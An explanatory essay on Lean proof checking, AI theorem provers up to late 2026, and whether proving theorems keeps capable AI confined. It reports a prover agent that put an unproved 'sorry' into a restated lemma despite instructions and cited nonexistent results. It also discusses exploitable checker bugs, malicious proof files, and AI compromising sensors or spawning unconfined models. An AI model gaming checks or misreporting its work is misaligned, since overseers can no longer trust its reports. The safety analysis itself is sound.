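# Machine-checked proofs and verified code as output-specified tasks for AI

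## What a machine-checked proof is and why its judge never looks at the world

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof in a formal language, detailed enough for a computer program to confirm every step. Programs that do this are called proof assistants. Most AI systems that prove theorems use one called Lean, an open-source project that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's own tutorial. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle whether a long argument holds, and engineers use them to show that a program does what its designers meant. Now that AI systems write such proofs too, people who worry about very capable AI have become interested in how little anyone needs to know to check one.

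Suppose somebody gives an AI two jobs, "prove this statement" and "raise this shop's sales". A judge needs only the statement and the proof to mark the first job, but to mark the second, the judge has to wait, perhaps until the end of the quarter, and then find out what customers bought and whether the sales figures are genuine.

A task is *output-specified* if its success depends only on properties of the thing handed over, such as a proof or a program. It is *outcome-specified* if its success depends on what happens in the world afterwards. Write s for a statement and p for a purported proof. The verdict on the proving job is then

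V(s, p) = 1 if p proves s, and 0 if it does not.

For the shop, let w be the state of the world at the end of the quarter. The verdict is

R(w) = 1 if sales in w beat the target, and 0 if they do not,

where w depends on how things stood at the start, on everything the AI did, and on everything that everybody else did. Whatever pushes w the right way counts towards success: a better window display, a batch of fake reviews, a fire at the rival shop. V has no argument for the world. There is no customer or competitor whose behaviour could turn a bad p into a good one, and V(s, p) will have the same value in a hundred years.

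Writing a proof that a referee will accept is a different task from writing a correct proof, because a referee's acceptance is an event in the world that depends on how tired the referee is and how confident the prose sounds. Mathematics has always relied on this kind of acceptance. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the result a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify everything they rely on. Even a proof's author can be unsure of it. In a 2026 talk, de Moura recalled that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 on the proof of one theorem and still had "some small lingering doubts" about it. In 2020 Scholze challenged others to formalise it. Johan Commelin led a team that did so in Lean, with only minor corrections. By de Moura's account, the team verified the proof without fully understanding it, which no referee could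 have done.

### From statement to verdict in Lean

Every object in Lean's language has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims, which is the kind of check that compilers routinely carry out on ordinary programs.

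A short theorem, that the square of an odd number is odd, illustrates the parts of a machine-checked proof. The example comes from de Moura's talk, with some names changed and line numbers added.

```
1   def IsOdd (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b + 1
2   theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
3     intro ⟨m, h⟩
4     simp [h, IsOdd]
5     exists 2 * m * m + 2 * m
6     lia
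```

Line 1 is a definition. A natural number a is odd if there is some b with a = 2b + 1. (Prop is Lean's type for statements.)

Line 2 names the theorem and, after the colon, gives the *formal statement* that for any natural number n, if n is odd then n × n is odd. This statement is the s in V(s, p). The word "by" opens a list of *tactics*, which are instructions for building the proof. At each point Lean displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and each tactic changes the goal until nothing remains.

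Line 3 unpacks the assumption that n is odd, which by definition means that n = 2m + 1 for some number m. The line introduces m and labels the equation h. The goal is now to prove that n × n is odd.

Line 4 unfolds the definition of oddness in the goal and replaces n with 2m + 1. The remaining goal is to find some k with (2m + 1)(2m + 1) = 2k + 1.

Line 5 supplies that k, which is 2m² + 2m. This is the only line that requires an idea from a person or an AI. The equation left to prove is (2m + 1)(2m + 1) = 2(2m² + 2m) + 1.

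Line 6 calls an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, which finds that both sides equal 4m² + 4m + 1. Lean reports that no goals remain.

If line 5 had given a wrong number, line 6 would have failed. De Moura's talk includes an example, an attempt to prove that 3 is odd with 2 as the witness. That would require 3 = 2 × 2 + 1, which Lean reports is false.

The six lines are tactics that build the actual proof, a *proof term* whose type has to match the statement. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of its tutorial, proves an even simpler theorem, that p and q together imply "p and q and p", using one script of five tactics and another of two. Lean builds exactly the same proof term from both. Lean's *kernel*, which makes the final decision, receives the term but not the tactics. It works out the term's type by the rules of Lean's logic and compares that type with the formal statement. If the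 two agree, after unfolding definitions and doing any necessary calculation, the kernel accepts the theorem.

Proofs in Lean start from *axioms*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Three are standard. Roughly, one lets mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, another lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets them treat related objects as the same object. Users can declare more, but a proof that relies on a false axiom does not establish its theorem. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Lean's reference manual therefore advises anyone who receives a proof to run a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including through the lemmas it uses. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because "sorry" counts as an axiom. So the s in V(s, p) has to include the definitions behind the statement and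 the list of permitted axioms.

Rejection carries much less information than acceptance. V(s, p) = 0 means that this p fails, and leaves open whether s is true.

### Why a small kernel lets a reader ignore the author

Lean separates finding a proof from checking one. Tactics, which search for proofs, can be large, clever and full of bugs. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a term, or may produce a wrong one, which the kernel then rejects. Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. The search can be as complicated as anyone likes, as long as it ends in a term that a small checker can verify. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the developer ammkrn, gives the example of Aesop, a popular library that searches for proofs. Aesop contains a definition that the kernel would reject, so its developers marked it "unsafe" and used it anyway. People still trust the proofs Aesop finds because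 the kernel checks each one. For the same reason, people can trust a checked proof from a neural network without knowing how the network works, who trained it, or whether it was trying to be helpful.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, calls for a kernel of "a few thousand lines of code". Lean's official kernel may be bigger than that. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the mathematician Floris van Doorn put it at about 20,000 lines in February 2025, though he added a question mark and warned that the kernel's boundary is not entirely sharp. Twenty thousand lines is a lot to audit by eye, but tiny compared with the software around it.

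The better safeguard is that anyone can write another kernel. Lean can export proof terms to a file that a separate program can check, and a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, compares such programs. In a round still in progress in late November 2026, it listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages ranging from Rust and Haskell to COBOL. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite and accepted all 150 valid ones. It also checked Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, in about 34 minutes of processor time, while the fastest entry took about one minute. Mathlib holds more than 200,000 theorems by over 750 contributors, which gives some idea of how much less work it takes to check proofs than to find them. A checker written in Fortran accepted six of the invalid proofs, an error that can be caught by running several kernels on the same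 file. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a checker for Lean in Lean itself and set out to prove parts of it correct, and in the process found a soundness bug (one that could let through a false theorem), which has since been fixed.

All this assumes that nobody attacks the computer on which the kernel runs. V is a mathematical function, but some machine has to compute it, and a Lean file is itself a program. Lean's reference manual warns that tactics can do anything when they run, so building a hostile file can compromise a user's system. For this purpose, it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious". For high-stakes cases, it recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox. Then, outside the sandbox, comparator replays the exported proof term through the kernel and confirms that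 the theorem matches the trusted statement. The reader must still trust only the logic, the kernel, comparator and its sandbox, and that the statement means what its author intended.

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes in his talk, thinks such precautions matter because reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward, is "just so good at finding these backdoors". He is surely right that it is bad to train against a proof assistant with an exploitable flaw. Still, the arson really does raise the shop's sales, whereas a forged acceptance leaves V(s, p) at 0, and anyone can find that out later by rerunning the check on a clean computer.

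### Verified code

*Verified code* is a program that comes with a *specification*, a formal description of what the program must do, and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. The claim that a program's result has a certain property for every input is a theorem like any other, so V applies unchanged, with the program now part of s. Lean suits this because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so program, specification and proof can all sit in one file. The proof covers every input, unlike a test, which tries only some. But the kernel checks the program as a mathematical object, and ammkrn points out that anyone who runs the compiled version also has to trust the compiler and the hardware. Somebody also has to write the specification, which can fail to capture what the program should do. De Moura adds that a specification for a voting system or a medical device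 encodes values as well as logic. Despite these limits, producing verified code is an output-specified task.

### Another use of the word "outcome"

Readers who come from AI safety may know "outcome" in a different sense. In 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, described a spectrum of ways to train machine-learning systems. At the process-based end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the outcome-based end, they optimise the whole system on its final results. Ought does not discuss theorem proving, but its definition of outcome-based training covers an AI that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its finished proof, however it got there. The task is also output-specified, because the "outcome" that earns the reward is a property of the proof.

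There is no contradiction, because Ought sorts systems by what the trainers supervise, while the distinction between output and outcome concerns what counts as success. Two of Ought's examples of outcome-based training differ in the second respect. MuZero is an AI that learned Go and chess by playing them, and the record of moves is enough to determine who won a game of Go. The other example is a business adviser that learns from the returns on its past trades and hires, so its success depends on the world, as the shop's does. Ought's main fear is that capable systems will raise their scores "by compromising sensors, corrupting institutions, or taking any other bad actions". The adviser, like any system scored on events in the world, has many ways to do this. A prover has fewer ways to cheat, such as exploiting a bug in the kernel, the machine that runs it, or a carelessly written statement.

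Ought also favoured process-based training because trainers often have no outcomes to learn from, and it gave theoretical research as an example. Formal proof is an exception because the kernel immediately accepts or rejects a proof, whether the problem is an exercise or one that no human has solved.

The kernel checks every step of the finished proof, but it doesn't supervise how the AI found the proof. It receives no information about the failed attempts, the tools the AI used, or where the computing power came from. V's output doesn't depend on the state of the world, but the search for a p that makes V equal 1 takes place in the world, and resources there can speed it up. So does an output-specified task confine the AI that does it? If it does, is there enough valuable work of this kind, when so much of what people want from AI resembles the shop's sales?

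## How AI provers work and what they had proved by late 2026

An AI prover has to find a proof that the kernel will accept. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves, but a prover working in Lean can use any tactic with any expression inside it. At line 5 of the odd-square proof, for example, it had to choose 2m² + 2m from infinitely many formulas. In 2024 the best-known prover was a specialised system trained on millions of exercises to choose the next step. By late 2026, general-purpose language models were doing better with little more than a way to run Lean and read its error messages.

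### AlphaProof, step by step

Google DeepMind announced the specialised system, AlphaProof, in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* sixteen months later, describes the method.

AlphaProof is built around a language model that was first pre-trained to predict text. The developers then trained it further on proofs written by people. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this stage used a large set of pairs from libraries such as Mathlib. Each pair consists of a proof state, meaning the goals that remain at some point in a proof, and the tactic that the human author used next. In the odd-square proof, the state after line 4 is "find k with (2m + 1)(2m + 1) = 2k + 1", and the tactic paired with it is line 5. A model trained on enough pairs can imitate the common steps.

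A prover can learn only so much by imitation, because people have written few formal proofs. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes this shortage as a constraint on earlier work and notes that ordinary mathematical text is orders of magnitude more plentiful. The developers needed more formal statements rather than more proofs, since Lean can check any proof the model produces. They therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate ordinary problems into formal statements, a process known as *autoformalisation*. The model translated about a million informal problems. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million. If the two figures describe the same training run, the translator wrote about eighty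 formal versions of each problem.

Some of those versions must have been wrong, but that matters less for training than one might expect. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement in Lean, and AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. If the translator drops a condition and makes a true problem false, disproving it is still good practice. But the disproof would not show whether the original problem was true.

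AlphaProof is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward comes from the result of Lean's check, written V(s, p) in the previous section. The model trains on each proof or disproof it finds that Lean accepts. This improves its chances on harder problems, and it then trains on those proofs as well. DeepMind took the algorithm from AlphaZero, its earlier program for chess, shogi and Go.

To find a proof, a prover combines the model's suggestions for the next tactic with a search that looks ahead. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new state, so the prover doesn't have to predict the tactic's effect. When several tactics might work, the search needs only one that does. But some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves one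 goal for the starting case and another for the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof works first on the goal it estimates to be hardest, because the time needed to finish the whole proof depends on the longest branch. Proving the starting case is also of little use if the step can't be proved.

AlphaProof has one more stage for the most difficult problems. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets a reward of zero each time and learns nothing. Hubert and colleagues therefore have the system generate millions of variants of the problem and train on them while it is still trying to solve the original. If the problem is about all whole numbers, a variant might make the same claim about even numbers only. The model will be able to solve some of the variants, and what it learns from them may help with the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It lets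 AlphaProof keep learning after its main training has ended, in response to the particular theorem it has been asked to prove.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tried AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry. The IMO has six problems, worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected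 the problems, marked the solutions.

The programs reached medal standard under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, although AlphaProof had to work out the answers as well as prove them correct. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Still, no AI system had reached medal standard before, even with extra time.

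AlphaProof was much weaker outside the Olympiad. It solved 56% of PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. Human experts wrote the formal statements for PutnamBench, which became the usual benchmark for provers over the next two years.

### From specialised provers to general models

A prover can write a whole proof, run it through Lean and see where it fails, instead of choosing one tactic at a time. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches and finds that whole-proof provers dominate the PutnamBench leaderboard. Whole-proof provers from 2025 were often still specialised. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained to break hard theorems into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages, and set a new record with models a twentieth of the size. Hilbert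 used one component to reason in ordinary language and another to write the Lean, and whenever a proof failed, it split the theorem into pieces and started again on each. It solved about 46% of PutnamBench at the first attempt and 70% when allowed 1,840 attempts at each problem.

Meanwhile, general models were catching up. In July 2025 a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 out of 42 at that year's IMO, a gold-medal result, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that combines search in Lean with informal reasoning, also reached gold-medal standard. For the 2025 Putnam, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports scores of 11 out of 12 for Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use Lean tools, and 12 each for AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent. Numina-Lean-Agent's score is surprising because its makers had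 not trained a prover. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, inside Anthropic's ordinary coding assistant, with tools for Lean and the option of consulting other models.

This is partly because Lean gives a prover more than a pass or fail result. The compiler runs the tactics before anything reaches the kernel, and it reports where each error is and which goals remain. A system that can read these messages and revise its work gets useful information from nearly every failure. A few years earlier, general models wrote Lean too badly to benefit. Requena and colleagues point out that specialised models now have their own drawback, since Lean and Mathlib change often and a model trained on an old version soon goes out of date.

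Requena and colleagues tested which parts of a prover matter most by building one up a part at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 random problems from PutnamBench. The model alone rarely succeeded in one attempt, and allowing up to 50 independent attempts helped only with the easier problems. Showing the model its previous attempt with Lean's error messages and letting it try again, repeatedly, produced the largest gain of any single change. The next largest came from memory, which kept the model from repeating old mistakes. Letting the model keep its own notes worked better than showing it its last five attempts, proving 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web also helped, but less.

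*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, applied the same idea to stronger models with larger budgets. Its prover, also called h1, is a *harness*, the program around a model that supplies its tools and tells it when to continue.

1. The model edits a Lean file. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals.
2. Between edits the model may search Mathlib, look up definitions or test a fragment of proof. Nothing in the harness tells it to make a plan or to divide the theorem into lemmas.
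3. When the model submits the file, or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
4. If the proof fails, another call to a language model condenses the whole episode into a summary of what is proved, what went wrong and which lemmas looked useful. The model starts again from the current file with this summary, until it succeeds or the money runs out.

h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Moalla and colleagues call this every solvable problem, which implies that the other two cannot be proved or disproved as written, and they credit two other provers, Humanfia and Aleph Prover, with the same result. Logical Intelligence, the company that developed Aleph, had not published how it works when Requena and colleagues found it at the top of the leaderboard. About two years after AlphaProof solved about half of the problems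 it was tested on, PutnamBench mainly measures how much it costs a prover to solve them.

h1 is most informative on cost, because Moalla and colleagues ran it with the same models as its rivals. Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns a separate agent to each. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 597 problems in up to four attempts, starting from informal proofs, at an estimated $1.47 per problem. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one attempt without informal proofs, at $1.08 per problem. With stronger models, the two systems each solved 642, and h1 was slightly more expensive, at $6.32 per problem against $5.80.

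Numina-Lean-Agent needed a special team of agents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000 for A5, the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam. In h1, GPT-5.2 solved A5 on its own for $81.52, and it also solved the other eleven problems.

A simple harness can still perform badly. In the loop that Requena and colleagues built, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5, but in h1 it overtook Opus on the same 100 problems with equal budgets. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more efficient tool use and to reusing text the model has already processed, which costs far less than new text. They were testing their own system, and dollar figures depend on companies' prices. However, Google DeepMind's experiments with AlphaProof's successor also supported the broad finding that a capable model with good feedback needs little special machinery, even though the developers had good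 reason to hope for the opposite.

Solutions to old Putnam problems are in print, so a model that proves them may simply be translating an argument it has seen into Lean, which is useful but easier than finding the argument. The 2026 IMO is better evidence, since a model released before the competition cannot have seen its problems. h1, using GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six, working from statements that the company Axiom had formalised. The same combination solved 90 of 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, on which popular open-source provers had earlier scored zero. It also proved 14 of the 23 theorems in another set at that level and solved 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, of which AlphaProof had solved 50. Moalla and colleagues report accepted attempts that took up to 95 hours and 1,123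 rounds of summarising, with proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

Proving small steps, however, has become very cheap. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven general models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from four finished Lean projects. Every model solved at least 45 and the best solved all 52, but these differences are too small to rank the models reliably. The cost varied much more, from 4 to 53 cents per solved lemma. The paper's system therefore uses an expensive model to direct the work and cheap ones to do most of the proving.

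The switch to general models makes it harder to confine an AI to proofs. AlphaProof's prover was trained to write Lean. The model inside h1 can do many other things, and only the harness limits it to Lean files and library searches. Requena and colleagues let their agent search the web because they wanted it to be useful in practice, and it did slightly better with web access.

### Open problems

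Competition problems are designed so that a clever student can solve them in an afternoon. Open problems may be much harder, and some are conjectures that are false. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing open problems, and an online catalogue lists over 1,200 problems by him and his collaborators. Formal Conjectures, a public repository, contains Lean versions of several hundred of them.

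*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large test of provers on open problems. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, tried all 353 Erdős statements then in the repository and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question.

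AlphaProof Nexus comes in several versions. In the basic one, independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise a proof with Lean's help, much as in h1. In the full version, Gemini can also call the original AlphaProof to fill gaps in a proof, and the copies share a pool of unfinished proofs from which they pick promising ones to continue. V can't guide this choice because it is 0 for every unfinished proof, however close to completion. Instead, a cheaper model compares the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts the results into Elo ratings, as for chess players.

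Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, illustrates how the full version works. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. Let B be the set defined the same way in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The problem asks whether A + B, the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B, has positive *lower density*. Roughly, this means that A + B always includes at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, once N is large. Counting does not settle the question. Up to N, A has roughly N^0.63 members and B has roughly N^0.5, which gives roughly N^1.13 pairs. Their sums would be enough to cover every number up to N if they were spread evenly, but they may not be.

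Early in the log, Gemini guesses that the density is zero. It writes an outline of a proof with the missing steps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder, and sends them to AlphaProof. Ten minutes later, AlphaProof has proved three and failed on the fourth, which is the claim that the density is zero and so contains nearly all the difficulty. Gemini writes that this lemma is too big and splits it into smaller ones, including that some powers of 3 are very close, in proportion, to powers of 4, and that A + B has gaps near those places. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proves everything in under three minutes.

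For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, the largest member of B below 256 is 85, and their sum is 206. The next members of A and B are 243 and 256, so A + B includes nothing from 207 to 242. Powers of 3 and 4 are similarly close, relative to their size, at ever larger scales, so such gaps keep appearing. The agent's proof applies this thinning repeatedly to show that the lower density of A + B is zero.

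Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler versions on the nine problems that the full one had solved. The basic agent solved all nine, although it cost more on the harder ones. Choosing only problems that the full version had solved favoured that version, so the result is quite strong evidence that the extra machinery saves money rather than making new theorems possible. The test does not show which of the other 344 problems a different design might have solved.

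In many of its best unfinished proofs, the agent put the whole difficulty of the problem into one lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words, and marked that lemma "sorry". It did this even when told not to. Other drafts relied on "established results" from the literature that turned out not to exist. A busy reader could miss either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean both left a "sorry" in the file.

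The same team used Gemini to formalise 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which records patterns people have noticed but not proved. The agent had to show that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before starting on the conjecture. It proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found to be correctly formalised and not previously known. It also answered a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years, and found a better step-size schedule for an optimisation algorithm, with a proof of how fast the algorithm converges.

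Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. The eight include two variants of Erdős problems, three OEIS conjectures, and the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state of nine particles with ten levels each. By April 2026, AxiomProver had solved and formalised Fel's conjecture, a question about sets of whole numbers closed under addition.

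### Navier–Stokes

The best-known result of 2026 is much more significant and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them for aircraft design and weather forecasts. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official formulation contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. A and B say that smooth motion always continues, and C and D say that it can break down.

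On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, getting longer and thinner and spinning faster, until its speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite. C and D allow an outside force only if it is smooth. This condition makes them hard to prove, because an infinitely strong force could easily produce infinite speeds. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations must all grow without limit, yet cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

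Lean played a different role here than in AlphaProof, because it checked the "analytical proof" after the proof had been found. OpenAI says that a large group of cooperating agents took about 88 hours to reach a resolution, and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalise it in Lean and verify it. Mathematicians usually work in this order too, although a team of people took much longer than 17 hours to formalise Scholze's theorem.

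The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the formal version as the most important part of the release because anybody can check it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but said its importance still depended on "further scrutiny". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. It also announced that its agents had found a similar breakdown, without any outside force, in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI acknowledged that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had first obtained the version with a force.

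### Formalising what people have already proved

A second line of progress is translating finished human proofs into Lean, as in the last 17 hours of the Navier–Stokes work. The largest example that Asher and colleagues describe is the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. A set of points in space that contains a line segment of length one in every direction can have zero volume, but by the theorem it must still have dimension three, in a technical sense that allows fractional dimensions. The Lean version follows a human proof by Guth, Wang and Zahl and runs to about 650,000 lines, some 90 times the length of the longest proof in the h1 study. An independent team at Nankai University and ByteDance produced part of it.

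In the spring of 2026, Asher and colleagues had agents move through fixed stages of writing, review and proof, with a person checking the results. By September, the model in charge was deciding what to delegate and when. In the last two weeks of the project, one researcher directing Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 finished the rest of the proof outside the system the team had built. The team measured the effect of hardly any of its design changes, so the evidence that work went faster without the system is only their own account. That account is more credible because people seldom report that they worked faster without a tool they built.

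*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a Lean proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. An agent called Gauss completed it in a project with Maryna Viazovska, the mathematician who solved the 8-dimensional case. Such proofs often require definitions that Mathlib lacks, and Lean can accept a definition that an agent has gotten wrong. *Turing Agent* (2026) mentions a system, Theo, that tests each new definition by trying to prove simple facts that should follow from it.

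Kakeya and sphere packing are therefore missing from the table below, which lists only results that were open when an AI system proved them.

| Date (2026) | System | What it proved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April | AxiomProver | Fel's conjecture on numerical semigroups | Solved and formalised in Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* |
| May | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 Erdős problems, 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures, and a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry | Lean proofs public; people on the team reviewed the Erdős and OEIS statements |
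| 1 August | An OpenAI system | Ten results on problems open for at least a decade | A Lean proof with each, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) |
| 8 September | OpenAI's unreleased model, with GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version | Breakdown of smooth solutions to Navier–Stokes with a smooth force (statements C and D) | Lean proof public; OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize |
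| 30 October | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 236 open targets in Formal Conjectures | Lean proofs accepted by a separate checker; Moalla and colleagues asked the repository to mark them as solved |

OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts in October, many with Lean proofs, which are too many for a table.

AlphaProof Nexus failed on about 97% of the Erdős problems it tried, and h1 failed on about the same share of its open targets. People had written these problems down, sometimes decades ago, because they could not solve them, so a 3% success rate at a few hundred dollars a problem is remarkable, though these systems are still far from proving whatever one asks. Both used publicly available models. OpenAI tried its stronger model on every open Millennium problem before moving the agents to Navier–Stokes, which looked most promising after the Euler result.

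## The case that proving theorems keeps a capable AI inside mathematics

Some people think an AI could become far better than any human at proving theorems and still be safe, as long as it did nothing else. They have four main arguments. Each assumes something about how developers build the prover, and the provers of 2026 differ a lot in that respect.

### A proof steers the world nowhere

An AI that has to raise a shop's sales must think of possible actions, predict the consequences of each, and pick the one that leads to the future it wants. If it is good enough at this, it can bring about a future that nobody else wants. An AI looking for a proof also searches an enormous space, but one made up of possible proofs. It doesn't need to predict how any of them would affect customers or competitors, and finding one doesn't push the world towards any particular future.

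Hubert and colleagues compare formal proof to "a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment". AlphaProof can return to any earlier state of the proof and try a different tactic, which nobody can do when running a shop.

In September 2021 the AI risk researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether this would hold for very capable systems. Ngo expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level "without having goals about real-world outcomes". He argued that human ancestors had to survive all day rather than solve maths problems, so evolution gave people the drives and skills for pursuing goals in the world. Training on questions and answers gives an AI little reason to develop the same traits, such as self-awareness and long-term memory. He imagined an AI that does good scientific work for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing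 over a week or a month.

Yudkowsky thought that Ngo underestimated how much proving theorems has in common with acting in the world, but he agreed with part of the argument. Human mathematicians pursue goals constantly, such as when they prove a lemma on the way to a theorem, so an AI prover would need something to direct its search. Yudkowsky suggested that a program like AlphaZero's, wrapped around a network that mostly recognises patterns, might do this and might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He concluded that a superhuman formal prover that wasn't an agent would plausibly be much easier to build than other superhuman systems. He was much less confident that it would help prevent a catastrophe.

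AlphaProof, which appeared almost three years later, fits his description well, since it uses an AlphaZero-style search around a network of 3 billion parameters. But it is far below the level that worried Yudkowsky, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about stronger provers.

One of Ngo's examples, that a prover might lack long-term memory, also looks less plausible now. h1 summarizes its own progress, which lets it work on a single theorem for up to 95 hours. An AI that can pursue one aim for days is better at proving hard theorems, so developers have a reason to supply this memory.

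The argument holds only if the AI can do nothing except propose steps in a proof. An AI that can send emails can affect the world, whatever its task. The argument also covers only the task, not the AI's aims. Training selects networks that find proofs, but a network might find them while pursuing some other aim.

### A prover needs no knowledge of people or machines

An AI would have to know it had operators before it could try to deceive them. The axioms of arithmetic contain nothing about operators, electricity, passwords or the Earth. If a prover could learn from axioms and definitions alone, as AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, even a brilliant one would have very little information it could use to deceive anyone.

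Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) assessed a broader version of this idea, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure its reasoning stayed within those subjects. Without detailed models of human behaviour, the AI would be much less able to deceive people.

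Hubinger judged each proposal by four criteria. One of them, outer alignment, is whether people would be happy with an AI that actually pursued the objective it was trained on. He thought STEM AI probably failed this criterion, because the best possible problem-solver would have goals, such as acquiring resources, that put it at odds with humans.

Hubinger's hopes for STEM AI rested on inner alignment, meaning whether training produces an AI that pursues the intended objective. If the model never considers anything outside its subject, dangerous behaviour may never develop. But he pointed out that a model thinking only about its own subject could still create another model that thinks about everything else. To prevent this, he thought developers could either stop the model from doing any goal-directed search or make sure it judges its outputs by a fixed standard rather than by their consequences.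 He expected both to be easier if the model had never learned to represent people, since modelling an agent may make a model more like one. Lean checks proofs against a fixed standard, so theorem proving is a natural place to try the second approach.

The other two criteria concern competitiveness. One is whether careful developers could train the AI without losing their lead over others. In 2020 Hubinger thought this depended on whether machine learning would progress as well on scientific problems as on language. Progress on language has since produced the best provers, which suggests that developers who train on mathematics alone would be at a disadvantage.

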